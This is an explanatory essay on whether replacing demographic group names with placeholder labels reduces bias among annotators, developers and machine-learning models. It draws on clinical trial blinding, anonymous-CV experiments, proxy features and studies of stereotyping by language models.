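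Slurs are the clearest case in which an annotator needs to know who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, while the same word from an outsider is still an insult. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators judged posts that used one of three such slurs. They classed the N-word as reclaimed in 73% of 600 annotations, the F-word in 49% of 600 and the B-word in 33% of 900. At these rates, an annotator who can't tell whether the writer belongs to the targeted group will often get the label wrong. A placeholder such as "Writer: Group 3" would not help, because the annotator needs to know whether Group 3 is the group that the slur targets.

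### The annotator's own background

A placeholder hides which demographic group a person in the data belongs to, but it doesn't change the annotator's own beliefs and experience, which also influence labels.

How much annotators' demographics matter seems to depend on the item being labelled. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which is partly about language models as annotators, analysed people's judgements of whether tweets were sexist. Demographic variables and unexplained error together accounted for only 8% of the variation, and the content of the tweets mattered far more. Yet the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, and less than half as high for Latino annotators as for white annotators. The annotator's gender made no significant difference.

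These results can both be right. Most people will agree about a tweet that is plainly abusive or plainly harmless, so a dataset full of such tweets will show little difference between demographic groups. Annotators' backgrounds have more influence on borderline cases, where a group label could also sway them most.

Dataset users usually can't check any of this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about their annotators' demographics. Only 33 reported gender, and three reported political leanings, even though *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests that politics may matter more than race for AAE tweets. Many datasets also combine several people's answers into one label by majority vote, which hides their disagreements.

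Instead of hiding identity, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) drew attention to it. In *Label from Somewhere*, they asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and record which parts of their own identity had felt relevant, which words had influenced them and why. The exercise encouraged people to slow down, imagine other perspectives and admit what they didn't know, and some reconsidered their view. But it also required them to think about personal and sometimes painful experiences for a crowdworker's fee.

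The study had no comparison group and did not measure bias, so it can't show that reflection produces fairer labels than hiding the demographic group would. But reflection addresses an influence that placeholders don't, and teams could use it when they can't hide the demographic group.

### What blinding does in clinical trials

Placeholders blind annotators poorly because so many cues remain. Medical researchers have tested how much blinding can achieve when it works. In many clinical trials, an outcome assessor judges whether each patient has recovered, for example by deciding whether a wound has healed. If the assessor knows who received the new treatment, hope or expectation may influence the verdict.

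Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and non-blinded assessors had judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective. For each trial they calculated two odds ratios, one from the blinded assessments and one from the non-blinded. Each compares the odds of treatment failure in the treated and control groups. An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment seems to work, and the lower it is, the larger the benefit. On average, the non-blinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, an exaggeration of 36%. For instance, if the blinded odds ratio were 0.75, the non-blinded one would typically be 0.48.

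The effect varied a lot between trials, and the average has a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96, so the true effect could be much larger than the average or quite small. Non-blinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded ones about all patients, especially those who had received the new treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients.

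Only a few judgements caused the exaggeration, which may be the most useful finding for annotation teams. Blinded and non-blinded assessors typically agreed on about 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the exaggeration in a typical trial. Teams often check label quality by measuring how often annotators agree. High agreement would not have revealed this bias, and it could similarly hide a small, consistent bias against one demographic group.

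Later studies found less evidence that blinding matters. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials with and without blinding. They found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects, whether the blinded people were patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors. They suggest that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that their method may have missed its effect. They still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

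The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different methods. Trials with and without blinding also differ in their patients, treatments and general quality, and any of these differences could mask an effect of blinding. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* makes this point, and notes that studies comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial have found exaggerations of 27% to 36%. Those comparisons are more convincing because both assessors judged the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of this whole literature, similarly rates the evidence from within trials as moderately certain and the evidence from comparisons between trials as weak. It concludes that the overall effect is modest and may not always run in the same direction.

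The effect of blinding also depends on the kind of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that a lack of blinding had practically no effect on results when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but clearly exaggerated results for subjective outcomes. This fits the idea that blinding can help only when a judgement leaves room for bias.

These trials don't show that "Gender 1" would improve annotators' labels. The assessors were biased by their hopes for a treatment, which may work differently from a demographic stereotype. They also couldn't easily tell who had received the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where the blinding had plainly failed, such as those where an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. A face can likewise reveal to an annotator the demographic group that a placeholder label hides.

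A team that wants results like these has to remove the cues from the data itself. For example, instead of recordings of job interviews, it could give annotators transcripts with names and pronouns removed. That would hide much about gender, but perhaps not about race or class if the speakers use different dialects.

### Anonymous job applications

Some employers have tried to remove those cues from hiring by taking names and other identifying details off job applications, in the hope that recruiters will judge everyone on merit. Unlike clinical blinding, this directly targets bias against demographic groups. Two large experiments found that it harmed people it was supposed to help.

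The French public employment service ran a trial that randomly assigned hiring firms, all of them volunteers, to receive either anonymous CVs or CVs with names. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that these firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the CVs were anonymous.

They give two explanations. The first is that the firms had chosen to take part. Employers who volunteer may already treat minority candidates relatively well, and anonymity would stop them from doing so. Firms that discriminate have less reason to sign up, so the trial can't show how anonymity would affect their hiring.

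The second explanation is that recruiters read the same CV differently when they know who wrote it. Suppose a candidate has a two-year gap in her employment history. A recruiter who sees that the candidate belongs to a minority may give the gap less weight because of the barriers she has probably faced. If the name is removed, the recruiter gives the gap its full weight. Much the same thing seems to have happened with the AAE tweets, where a word that looked bad by itself looked better once annotators knew more about the writer.

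The Australian government ran a similar experiment on its own staff. *Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) studied how more than 2,100 public servants from 15 agencies shortlisted applicants for senior jobs. They were randomly assigned to see applications with or without identifying details. Hiscox had expected anonymity to help women and ethnic minorities. "We found the opposite", he said in a news report quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *flying blind* (2017), and he urged agencies to be cautious about blind recruitment.

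The Australian result suggests that these public servants favoured women and minority candidates when they could identify them. They may do so in their normal work, but they might behave differently when choosing a real colleague. The job in the study was hypothetical, as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet acknowledges, and shortlisting an applicant had no consequences for them. Some may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, a concern Sap and colleagues raise about their own annotators.

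Both experiments show that hiding a group's identity removes favourable treatment along with unfavourable treatment, although neither used placeholders and a recruiter's decision is not the same as an annotator's label. In the previous section's simple model of guessing, *b* was the extra harshness an annotator shows towards women. If the annotator is more lenient towards women, *b* is negative, and a placeholder that works perfectly still brings the gap to zero, so women get worse ratings than before.

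Whether hiding the group reduces bias depends on why the annotator was lenient. Hiding it makes her labels less accurate if she was correcting for a real problem, such as a dialect that others misread, but probably makes them more accurate if she only wanted to seem fair.

A team can find out which way its annotators are biased before it hides any group information. As in the trials with two kinds of assessor, one set of annotators could label a few hundred items with information about the group, and another set could label the same items without it. If the labels differ, people who know the dialect or the job well can decide which label is right.

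## Do placeholder labels make developers less biased?

Placeholders are more likely to hide a group's identity from developers than from annotators, because developers often see only tables of numbers. But developers make many of their most important decisions before they have any tables in which to replace group names, and they need the real names to make some later decisions well. Placeholders seem most useful when a team interprets its results. Medical researchers have tried something similar with coded treatment groups.

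### Which categories exist

Using the labels "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" assumes that there are two genders. Whoever defined the column made that choice before the placeholders hid which group was which, and knew how they were sorting people. A colleague who opens the file later can't tell which label means women, but inherits both categories and has little reason to question them.

Developers very often use only two gender categories. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites Os Keyes's finding that 94.8% of papers on automatic gender recognition (software that infers a person's gender) treated gender as binary and did not acknowledge that transgender people exist. Beretta's *Gender in Pixels* reviewed more than 60 papers on gender bias in computer vision and found that such studies also mostly treat gender as binary.

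Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 15 of them identify as non-binary. If the developer's gender column allows only two values, the developer must either drop those 15 people or put them in one of the two groups. If the hiring model then wrongly rejects nine of them, comparisons based on that column won't reveal it. A reader can at least see who is missing when the values are "woman" and "man", but can't tell whether anyone was left out when they are "Gender 1" and "Gender 2". Adding "Gender 3" would help, but someone who knows what the labels mean has to decide who belongs in it.

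Developers can also misunderstand what a column records. In *Sex Trouble*, a paper about medical machine learning, Albert and Delano (2022) use the term "sex confusion" for failing to establish what "sex" in a dataset does and doesn't mean. They also warn researchers not to assume that sex assigned at birth is the relevant variable for most applications. A hospital's "sex" column might hold what a midwife wrote down at birth or what the patient told a receptionist last year, and a transgender man could be "F" in the first case and "M" in the second. A careful developer who sees the heading "sex" has a reason to ask which it is, but she couldn't tell from "Attribute A", with the values 1 and 2, that there is anything to ask about.

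These problems also arise with categories other than demographic groups. The MIT Media Lab gives the example of a fruit and vegetable classifier, whose developer has to decide where to put tomatoes, which botanists call fruit and nutritionists call vegetables. Renaming the classes "Plant 1" and "Plant 2" would not remove that decision.

### What to predict and which data to collect

The team building a hiring model also has to decide what the model should predict. A model that predicts whom recruiters would shortlist would copy the recruiters' preferences, and one that predicts who would get a good performance review would copy the managers'. Predicting who would stay for two years would count against people who left to look after a child, most of whom are women.

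A placeholder doesn't affect this choice, because the team can make it without looking at a gender column. Thinking about named groups would probably help, because a developer who asks how each option would treat women is more likely to notice the problem with the two-year target than one who asks how it would treat Gender 1.

Automatic gender recognition software predicts the demographic group itself. Researchers have tried to infer gender from handwriting, gait and skin care habits. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* points out that almost nobody believes these determine a person's gender, and a correlation is not enough to justify using them to assign genders to people. For a 2018 study listed on the University of Colorado's *Identity + Algorithms* page, researchers interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom designed technology. Their attitudes to automatic gender recognition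 were overwhelmingly negative, and they doubted that software could recognise something so subjective. They objected to a machine guessing their gender, so they would have the same objection if it returned a placeholder such as "Gender 2".

Placeholders can make it harder for the team to decide which data to collect. If the model does badly on Gender 1 because the training data contain too few of those applicants, the obvious remedy is to find more of them. To do that, the team needs the key to the labels, unless it already has a large pool of coded records to draw from.

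Collecting more data may not be enough. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, warn that a demographically balanced dataset doesn't guarantee balanced predictions, because a learning algorithm can favour one group regardless of the proportions in the data. They cite earlier work on toxic comments in which some models trained only on women's labels still made predictions that matched men's labels more closely.

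### Where to set the threshold and which gap to fix

A placeholder can hide something from developers only once a model has produced results for them to look at. Suppose the hiring model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the company interviews everyone above a threshold. The team is choosing between two thresholds, and these invented figures show the effect of each.

| Threshold | Qualified Gender 1 applicants rejected | Qualified Gender 2 applicants rejected | Unqualified applicants interviewed |
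|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| 50 | 6% | 3% | 25% |

The lower threshold halves the errors against Gender 1 and narrows the gap from eight percentage points to three, but the company would interview two and a half times as many unqualified people. The company cannot calculate whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. Cambo and Gergle describe choosing how many errors to accept, and which kinds, as a value decision.

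The group's name could easily influence such a decision. A developer might think the extra interviews waste money if they mostly benefit women, but are a sensible precaution if they mostly benefit men. With placeholders, she must decide whether an eight-point gap is acceptable without knowing which group it affects. If she would have been more generous to women, the placeholder prevents that too, much as anonymous applications did in the French and Australian hiring experiments.

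Placeholders could also help a team that has time to fix only one problem. Suppose the model has an error gap of eight points on gender and six on age. If the axes are labelled "Attribute A" and "Attribute B", a developer who cares more about one of them can't favour it, and will probably start with the larger gap. That isn't always the right choice, because the smaller gap may affect more people or add to a disadvantage that the same people already face elsewhere. The developer can't take that existing disadvantage into account without knowing who they are.

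She then has to find the cause. If she knows that Gender 1 means women, she may quickly think of career breaks and check whether the model penalises them. Without the name, she would have to check the features one at a time. She might well find the same cause, but a thorough investigation usually also reveals which group a label stands for. Once she saw that Gender 1 applicants had more breaks for childcare, she would know they were women.

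Naming groups can also pressure companies to act. The Gender Shades project audited three commercial face-analysis systems and found that all of them performed worst on Black women. According to *End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021), all three companies updated their systems within months, and the gaps between lighter- and darker-skinned people and between men and women narrowed. The publicity may have mattered more than the names, but newspapers would probably have taken little interest if the results had been reported with placeholder labels such as "Gender 1" and "Skin Type 2".

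### Viewpoints built into a model

Developers, like annotators, bring their own beliefs to the work, and a placeholder label doesn't change those beliefs. Social scientists use "positionality" to mean the viewpoint that people have because of their background and place in society. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) interviewed technology workers about how they shape identity concepts in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. They argue that products reflect the positionality of the people who make them.

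Cambo and Gergle extend this idea to the model itself. A model that detects toxic comments has to separate rude comments from acceptable ones, and people disagree about which are which. They use "model positionality" to mean the model's social and cultural position relative to the people who build it, label its data and use it.

The model's position comes partly from decisions that look purely technical. When annotators disagree, the developer chooses how to measure their agreement and how much is enough, and there is no standard threshold. She then often labels each comment by majority vote, even if the majority is narrow. These decisions don't involve the names of demographic groups, so placeholders can't affect them.

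Cambo and Gergle propose that developers examine their viewpoints instead of trying to work without one. Their method has four steps:

1. Software sorts the words in a large set of comments into recurring topics. In their own case, 13 topics worked best.
2. For each annotator, the software builds a table of how that person tends to label comments on each topic. Cambo and Gergle call this table an "annotator fingerprint".
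3. The developer labels a sample of comments and gets a fingerprint of her own. The model gets one as well, based on its predictions.
4. The software measures how similar the fingerprints are and groups annotators who label in similar ways.

A developer can then see whose judgements the model resembles, and whether those judgements are mostly her own. The groups in the last step are based on how people label, not on their gender or race. Cambo and Gergle prefer this grouping partly because people in the same demographic group don't always share an opinion. In one dataset of toxic comments, women agreed with each other less than men did, so it would be hard to say what "the women's view" was.

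This approach conflicts with the reasoning behind placeholders. Cambo and Gergle draw on the philosopher Donna Haraway, who in 1988 criticised the "god trick" of presenting knowledge as if nobody in particular had produced it. She argued that people become more objective by acknowledging where they stand than by claiming to be neutral. Neutral names in a file could create the same false impression, particularly if a team tells its customers that it developed a model "blind to gender" even though it chose the categories, the target and the threshold.

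The method also needs real names when a developer decides how much weight to give annotators' labels. Cambo and Gergle imagine a group of annotators who systematically mark African American English as toxic, and suggest that a developer might give their labels less weight or ignore them. If the file called the dialect "Dialect A", the developer would see that these annotators treated it harshly but would have much less reason to suspect prejudice.

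They demonstrate the technique on Wikipedia comments, but this can't show that developers who study their own fingerprints build fairer models than those who don't. The evidence for this alternative is therefore no stronger than the evidence for placeholders.

### Writing both interpretations before opening the key

The closest tested parallel to a developer reading a results table with placeholder labels is a clinical trial analyst who sees the treatment groups only as "A" and "B".

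*Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (Järvinen et al., 2014) describes a procedure for interpreting results before knowing which group received the treatment. The researchers look at the main result with the groups coded A and B. They write one interpretation assuming that A received the new treatment and another assuming that A was the control group. Once they agree to make no more changes, they sign the document. They then break the code, choose the interpretation that matches the actual groups, and finish the paper. As a further safeguard, someone outside the team can review the document before the code is broken.

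An AI team could do the same with error rates of 12% for Gender 1 and 4% for Gender 2. It might write:

- If Gender 1 is women, the model probably penalises career breaks, and the release should wait until this is fixed.
- If Gender 1 is men, the sample is too small to be sure, and the release can go ahead while the team watches for problems.

These two conclusions are hard to defend together, because the same sample size can't be adequate for one and too small for the other. Someone who had known from the start that Gender 1 was men could have written only the second conclusion and never noticed the double standard.

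In a drug trial, the two interpretations should differ, because the same numbers mean the drug works in one case and does harm in the other. An error gap is more nearly the same problem whichever group has more errors, so the team should have to explain why it would take the gap more seriously for one group than for the other. Some differences are legitimate. For example, career breaks are a more likely explanation if women are the group with more errors.

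The procedure becomes impractical with more groups. Five racial groups could match five placeholders in 120 ways, and adding two genders makes 240. A team could avoid this by writing a rule that applies to every group, such as "delay the release if any group's error rate is more than five points above another's". But if the team commits to this rule before seeing the results and then follows it, the group names can have little influence on the decision, whether or not the table uses placeholders.

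The evidence that blinded interpretation works is weak. Järvinen and colleagues describe two applications and report that they found the procedure practical, efficient and useful, but they had designed it themselves and report no comparison with researchers who interpreted the same data without blinding. They write in their title that the method can "effectively diminish" bias, but in their conclusion only that it "may decrease" misleading interpretation. The paper does establish that researchers can carry out the procedure, which is a reason to try it, since it takes an AI team little more than a meeting and a second page of notes.

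### Trials with blinded statisticians

A larger study compared trials whose statisticians were blinded, meaning they did not know which patients had received which treatment, with trials whose statisticians were not. *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* (Iflaifel, Sprange and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 trials funded by two British public programmes. Published reports often did not make clear whether the statistician was blinded, so the researchers wrote to the trial teams and found out for 152 trials.

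They then counted how many trials reported a statistically significant result for a primary outcome, the main thing a trial is designed to measure.

| Statistician before the final analysis | Trials | Significant primary result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 69 | 19 | 28% |
| Not blinded | 83 | 23 | 28% |

After adjustment for some other differences between the trials, the odds of a significant result were practically the same without blinding as with it (1.02 times as high). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 2.13. If 28% of trials with blinded statisticians find a significant result, the figure for trials without blinding could be from about 16% to 45%. The team acknowledges on its poster *Blinding of Trial Statisticians* that some uncertainty remains.

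A bigger sample would not solve every problem, because the trials were not randomly assigned to have blinded statisticians. Only one of the 16 surgery trials definitely had a blinded statistician, compared with 45 of the 89 trials of complex interventions (treatments with several interacting parts). The trials with blinded statisticians also reached their recruitment targets more often and had more missing data. The researchers adjusted for recruitment, multiple comparisons and whether other people in the trial were blinded, but some of the remaining differences could have hidden an effect of blinding.

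The study also relied on a count of significant primary results, which a statistician may have little power to change. Researchers normally write down the plan for a trial's main analysis before the results arrive, so a biased statistician can't easily turn a failed trial into a successful one. She has more freedom in secondary analyses and in wording the conclusions, but the count wouldn't detect bias in either.

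Blinding patients, clinicians and outcome assessors seemed to matter more than blinding statisticians. When a trial had failed to blind patients, clinicians or outcome assessors, the odds of a significant result were three times as high (interval 1.16 to 7.78). Iflaifel and colleagues suggest that these people may have more opportunity to influence the findings. This would imply that AI teams should worry more about the people who produce the data than about those who analyse them. But developers have far more freedom than trial statisticians, because they usually have no analysis plan that prevents them from changing the categories, the target and the threshold after seeing the results.

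### Coded groups don't count as blinding

It is also unclear how many of the 69 blinded statisticians worked with anything like placeholders, because trial teams inevitably applied different definitions of blinding, according to Iflaifel and colleagues. *Guidance for achieving a risk proportionate approach to blinding statisticians* (2022), from the same project, defines a blinded statistician as one who has no access to the treatment groups, even in coded form, or to any data that might reveal them. It uses the term "pseudo-blinding" for cases where a statistician sees coded groups without their names. By this standard, a developer who works with "Gender 1" and "Gender 2" is not blinded.

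One practical reason for this guidance is that codes often fail to conceal the groups, because a distinctive side effect or an unequal split between them can reveal which is which. Another is that codes may encourage people to guess, consciously or not. The guidance makes this point about the committees that monitor a trial's safety, but it seems just as likely to apply to a developer who spends months with the same two labels.

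Blinding also has drawbacks. In focus groups with 37 people who work on trials, participants felt that blinding made a trial look less biased and protected statisticians from pressure to reveal results early. But they also felt that statisticians who know the groups understand the data better and make fewer false assumptions. Placeholder labels could cause AI developers the same difficulty. Suppose someone accidentally swapped the gender codes in half of a company's personnel records. A developer who saw named labels would soon notice hundreds of men on maternity leave, but one who saw placeholders would find maternity leave in both groups and might conclude that the column covers all parental leave.

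The most useful advice for AI teams may be about when to unblind. The guidance recommends that statisticians who write or review the analysis plan stay blinded until it is approved, which it says removes some of the risk of bias. If they also stay blinded until the data are final, they have effectively no risk of introducing bias. A developer could likewise decide how to measure errors, which records to exclude and how large a gap is acceptable before she sees any results by group. She would then learn the group names when she needed them to investigate, after making the choices most open to bias.

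### One recognisable record

A single record can also reveal what a placeholder means throughout a dataset, and this problem gets worse as the dataset grows. SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, part of a widely used guideline for planning clinical trials, warns against giving every patient in a treatment group the same code. If all the patients on a new drug are labeled "A" and one has a reaction that only the drug could cause, anyone who sees that record learns what "A" means for the whole trial. With a separate code for each patient, the reaction would reveal only that patient's treatment.

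"Gender 1" is a fixed code of this kind. Suppose a developer is working with 5,000 personnel records from her own company, with the names removed. One record is for a finance director with 31 years' service, and the developer knows that this director is a woman. The record is labeled "Gender 1", so the developer now knows the gender recorded for all 5,000 people.

Such an accident can be likely even if the developer is unlikely to recognise any particular record. If she has a one in 1,000 chance of recognising each record, and these chances are independent, she has a 99% chance of recognising at least one record in a file of 5,000. The possibility that the file is wrong about the finance director offers little protection. If 95% of the entries are correct, one familiar record makes her 95% sure of the key, and a second that agrees with it makes her 99.7% sure. Under the earlier formula for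 guessing, more than 99% of the original bias would then remain.

Clinical trials can avoid the problem by giving each participant a different code, but a developer can't compare women with men if every person has a different label. She could use new codes for each file, so that "Gender 1" means women in one and men in the next, which would limit the damage from a leak as long as no recognisable person appears in both. It would be safer for somebody else to calculate the error rates and give her only the finished table, which contains no individuals she could recognise. She could still guess the groups from the results, and it would be hard to find out how much that mattered. SPIRIT notes that some researchers test blinding by asking people to guess the groups, but that nobody is sure how to interpret the answers.

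## Do placeholder labels change what a model learns?

Renaming groups doesn't affect an ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, because its calculations don't use the names. Language models process a label as text, so replacing "woman" with "Gender 1" can change their output. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, replacing group names with neutral ones removed a language model's bias when the name was the only cue to the group, but bias often remained when there were other cues.

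### Class names in an ordinary classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into K classes. It gives each class k a score z(k), then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the scores, to reduce a penalty called the loss. If y is the correct class, the loss for that photograph is

L = −log p(y)

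Here k and y are positions in a list of names, such as 1 or 2. The program looks up the names only to display a result, so editing the names can't affect the loss.

Renaming may also change the order of the classes, because software often sorts them alphabetically. "Man" comes before "woman", but if "Gender 1" stands for women, they move from position 2 to position 1. Let π(k) be the new position of the class that used to be at k, and move each class's weights along with it. Then:

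1. Each class keeps its score, so z′(π(k)) = z(k).
2. The sum in the denominator has the same terms in a different order, so p′(π(k)) = p(k).
3. The correct class has moved from y to π(y), so the new loss is −log p′(π(y)) = −log p(y), which is the old loss.

This table shows the calculation for one photograph of a woman.

| Position | Old name | Score | Probability | New name | Score | Probability |
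|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 0.5 | 0.27 | Gender 1 (women) | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | woman | 1.5 | 0.73 | Gender 2 (men) | 0.5 | 0.27 |

The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, under either set of names. If the old classifier misclassifies 12 of 100 women and 4 of 100 men, the reordered one makes the same 16 mistakes, and the gap in error rates is still eight percentage points.

Each training step also changes the two versions in matching ways, so they stay equivalent throughout. In practice, training starts from random weights, and reordering the classes may change which weights each class starts with. The results could then differ slightly, as they would between two runs of the same training, but neither group would have a systematic advantage.

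A hiring model usually takes gender as an input rather than predicting it. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 in a gender column reverses the sign of the weight a linear model learns for it. With three or more groups, shuffling the codes can change the model's predictions. If a team enters "Group 1", "Group 2" and "Group 3" as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a linear model treats Group 2 as halfway between the others. Giving each group its own yes-or-no column avoids this.

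### Removing the group from the inputs

Deleting the gender column, unlike renaming it, gives the model less information. Researchers call deletion "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". It prevents a model from using the column directly, but the remaining columns may contain proxies for gender.

Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose five features of a job application, such as a hobby or a career break, are each 1.5 times as common among women as among men and occur independently. If half the applicants are women, someone with all five has about an 88% chance of being a woman, since the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1.

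A model doesn't need to identify anyone's gender to use these features. If past recruiters shortlisted fewer women, features more common among women will predict rejection, and training will give them negative weights. Amazon's internal hiring algorithm penalised résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". People usually blame this on Amazon's past hiring decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out another possible cause, which is that the model may have lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender and used gendered words as a substitute.

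Images contain proxies in surprising places. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the person in a photograph was labeled "male" or "female". They chose the COCO and Open Images datasets because both are widely used and have annotations they could use to derive gender labels. They then hid parts of the photographs, and trained and tested a new classifier on each altered version.

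The table shows how well a classifier could still predict gender in COCO. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "female" image as more likely to be female than a random "male" one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
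| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A white rectangle where the person was, on black | 58.0% |
| The photograph's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

A classifier could predict gender to some extent from just three numbers describing the average colour of a picture. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were in close-ups and generally had lighter skin. A classifier given a list of the objects in each picture did better, with an AUC of 75.4%. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women.

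Some of this may come from the annotators. If they assumed that a distant skateboarder was a man, a classifier could learn to associate skateboards with men. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that their study also doesn't show that a model trained for another task would use these cues, or that using them would harm anyone.

Removing the cues can damage the data. Meister and colleagues examined a method that learns to erase gendered parts of an image, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background. An object recognition model may need those pixels. The researchers recommend keeping track of gender and correcting for it, for example by training a separate classifier for each group. Placeholders would work for this, because the method uses only the grouping of the images, whatever the groups are called.

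### Masked applications and a rubric

Isley and colleagues tested whether removing gendered wording prevents a model from learning biased judgements. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then made biased copies by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting *b* from women's. They trained models on the biased scores, using an embedding of each application (a list of numbers that represents its text).

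To measure a model's bias, they rewrote each application to make the applicant seem male or female, and compared the scores. Their mathematical analysis gives

bias = baseline + 2*b* × *D*

where the baseline is the bias of a model trained on the correct scores. *D* is the average difference between the two versions in the probability that the applicant is a man, judging only by the embedding. If the embedding reveals nothing about gender, *D* is zero and the model doesn't inherit the bias in the scores.

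In these applications *D* was 0.912, so the models inherited nearly all of it. The baseline was −0.67, slightly in women's favour. If *b* is 1, the formula gives men an advantage of about 1.15 points. When *b* reached 2.5, almost no women were among the top 20% of applicants, the share the researchers assumed the programme would admit.

Before making the embeddings, they then masked names, pronouns, titles, family terms such as "daughter" and gendered job titles such as "waitress" in the applications. This is close to what placeholders would do inside a text. A model could predict gender with an AUC of 99.6% from the original embeddings and 81.2% from the masked ones. Masking therefore removed the obvious cues but left enough subtle differences for a model to reproduce some of the bias.

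A common bias test swaps the names and pronouns in the applications a company receives and checks whether the model's scores change. If placeholders replace those names and pronouns before scoring, the model always passes, because the two versions become identical. It would pass even if it gave lower scores to the kinds of applications that women tend to write.

As an alternative to masking applications, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to choose what information the prediction model would use. Their rubric had 396 measures, such as calculus grades, years of work in each sector and how strongly a referee endorsed the applicant. Language models scored every application on each measure, and the prediction model received only those scores. It showed virtually no bias in the swapping test. At every level of bias in the training scores, it also admitted more women and better-qualified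 classes than models using masked applications.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, since the "correct" scores came from admissions officers who look for the things it measures. However, other measures of quality gave the same pattern. A rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and biased training scores can still distort the weights. For example, if women do more public service, a model trained on scores biased against women may give public service too little weight.

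### Names in a language model's prompt

The proof that renaming has no effect applies only when the calculation doesn't use the name. A name in a language model's prompt is part of the input. The model has learned from its training text which words tend to appear near "woman" or "Lakisha", and these associations can affect what it writes next.

Many teams now use language models to label text. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 211 short biographical texts and varied only the first name, using names typical of different ethnic groups in the United States. He asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person seemed intelligent or lazy, and collected about four million answers.

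The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" for each group than for people with White names, in percentage points. Each group had 741 comparisons, one for every combination of model and question.

| Names | Significant comparisons | Self-disciplined | Some other average differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 37 | −2.6 | hireable +7.6, warm −2.4, emotional +1.9 |
| Asian | 31 | −3.1 | intelligent +4.3, sociable −4.0, confident −3.6 |
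| Black | 30 | −6.0 | hireable +3.1, warm −2.3, aggressive +1.2 |
| Hispanic | 18 | −2.8 | intelligent +3.6, science or technology background −2.7, poor +2.2 |

Most of these effects are small, and only about 4% of the comparisons were statistically significant, but the models largely agreed on the direction. For instance, 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive. Hiring was an exception to the generally negative pattern, and Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for a bias that is easy to check.

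He did not test placeholders, but they are more promising here than with human annotators because a team can control everything a language model receives about a text. Replacing "Lakisha" with "Person A" would remove the only difference between these biographies.

*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) compared names with placeholders using 6,048 puzzles in which a model follows clues to match people with jobs, foods and other items. Each puzzle had three versions with the same logical structure. In one, the answer fitted gender stereotypes, such as Alice being the nurse and Ben the doctor. In another, the answer reversed those stereotypes. The neutral version called the people "Person A" and "Person B" and assigned the items at random.

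The next table shows the average number of swaps needed to correct a model's answers in the column with the stereotyped items. The results are for the smallest puzzles, which have two people and three categories.

| Model | Fits stereotype | Placeholders | Contradicts stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
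| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The names acted as a hint, which helped when the stereotype was right and misled the models when it was wrong. Placeholders removed this hint, and the models made roughly as many errors as they averaged across the other two versions. Their errors depended less on stereotypes, but they were no better at logic. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may solve such small puzzles without errors whatever names are used.

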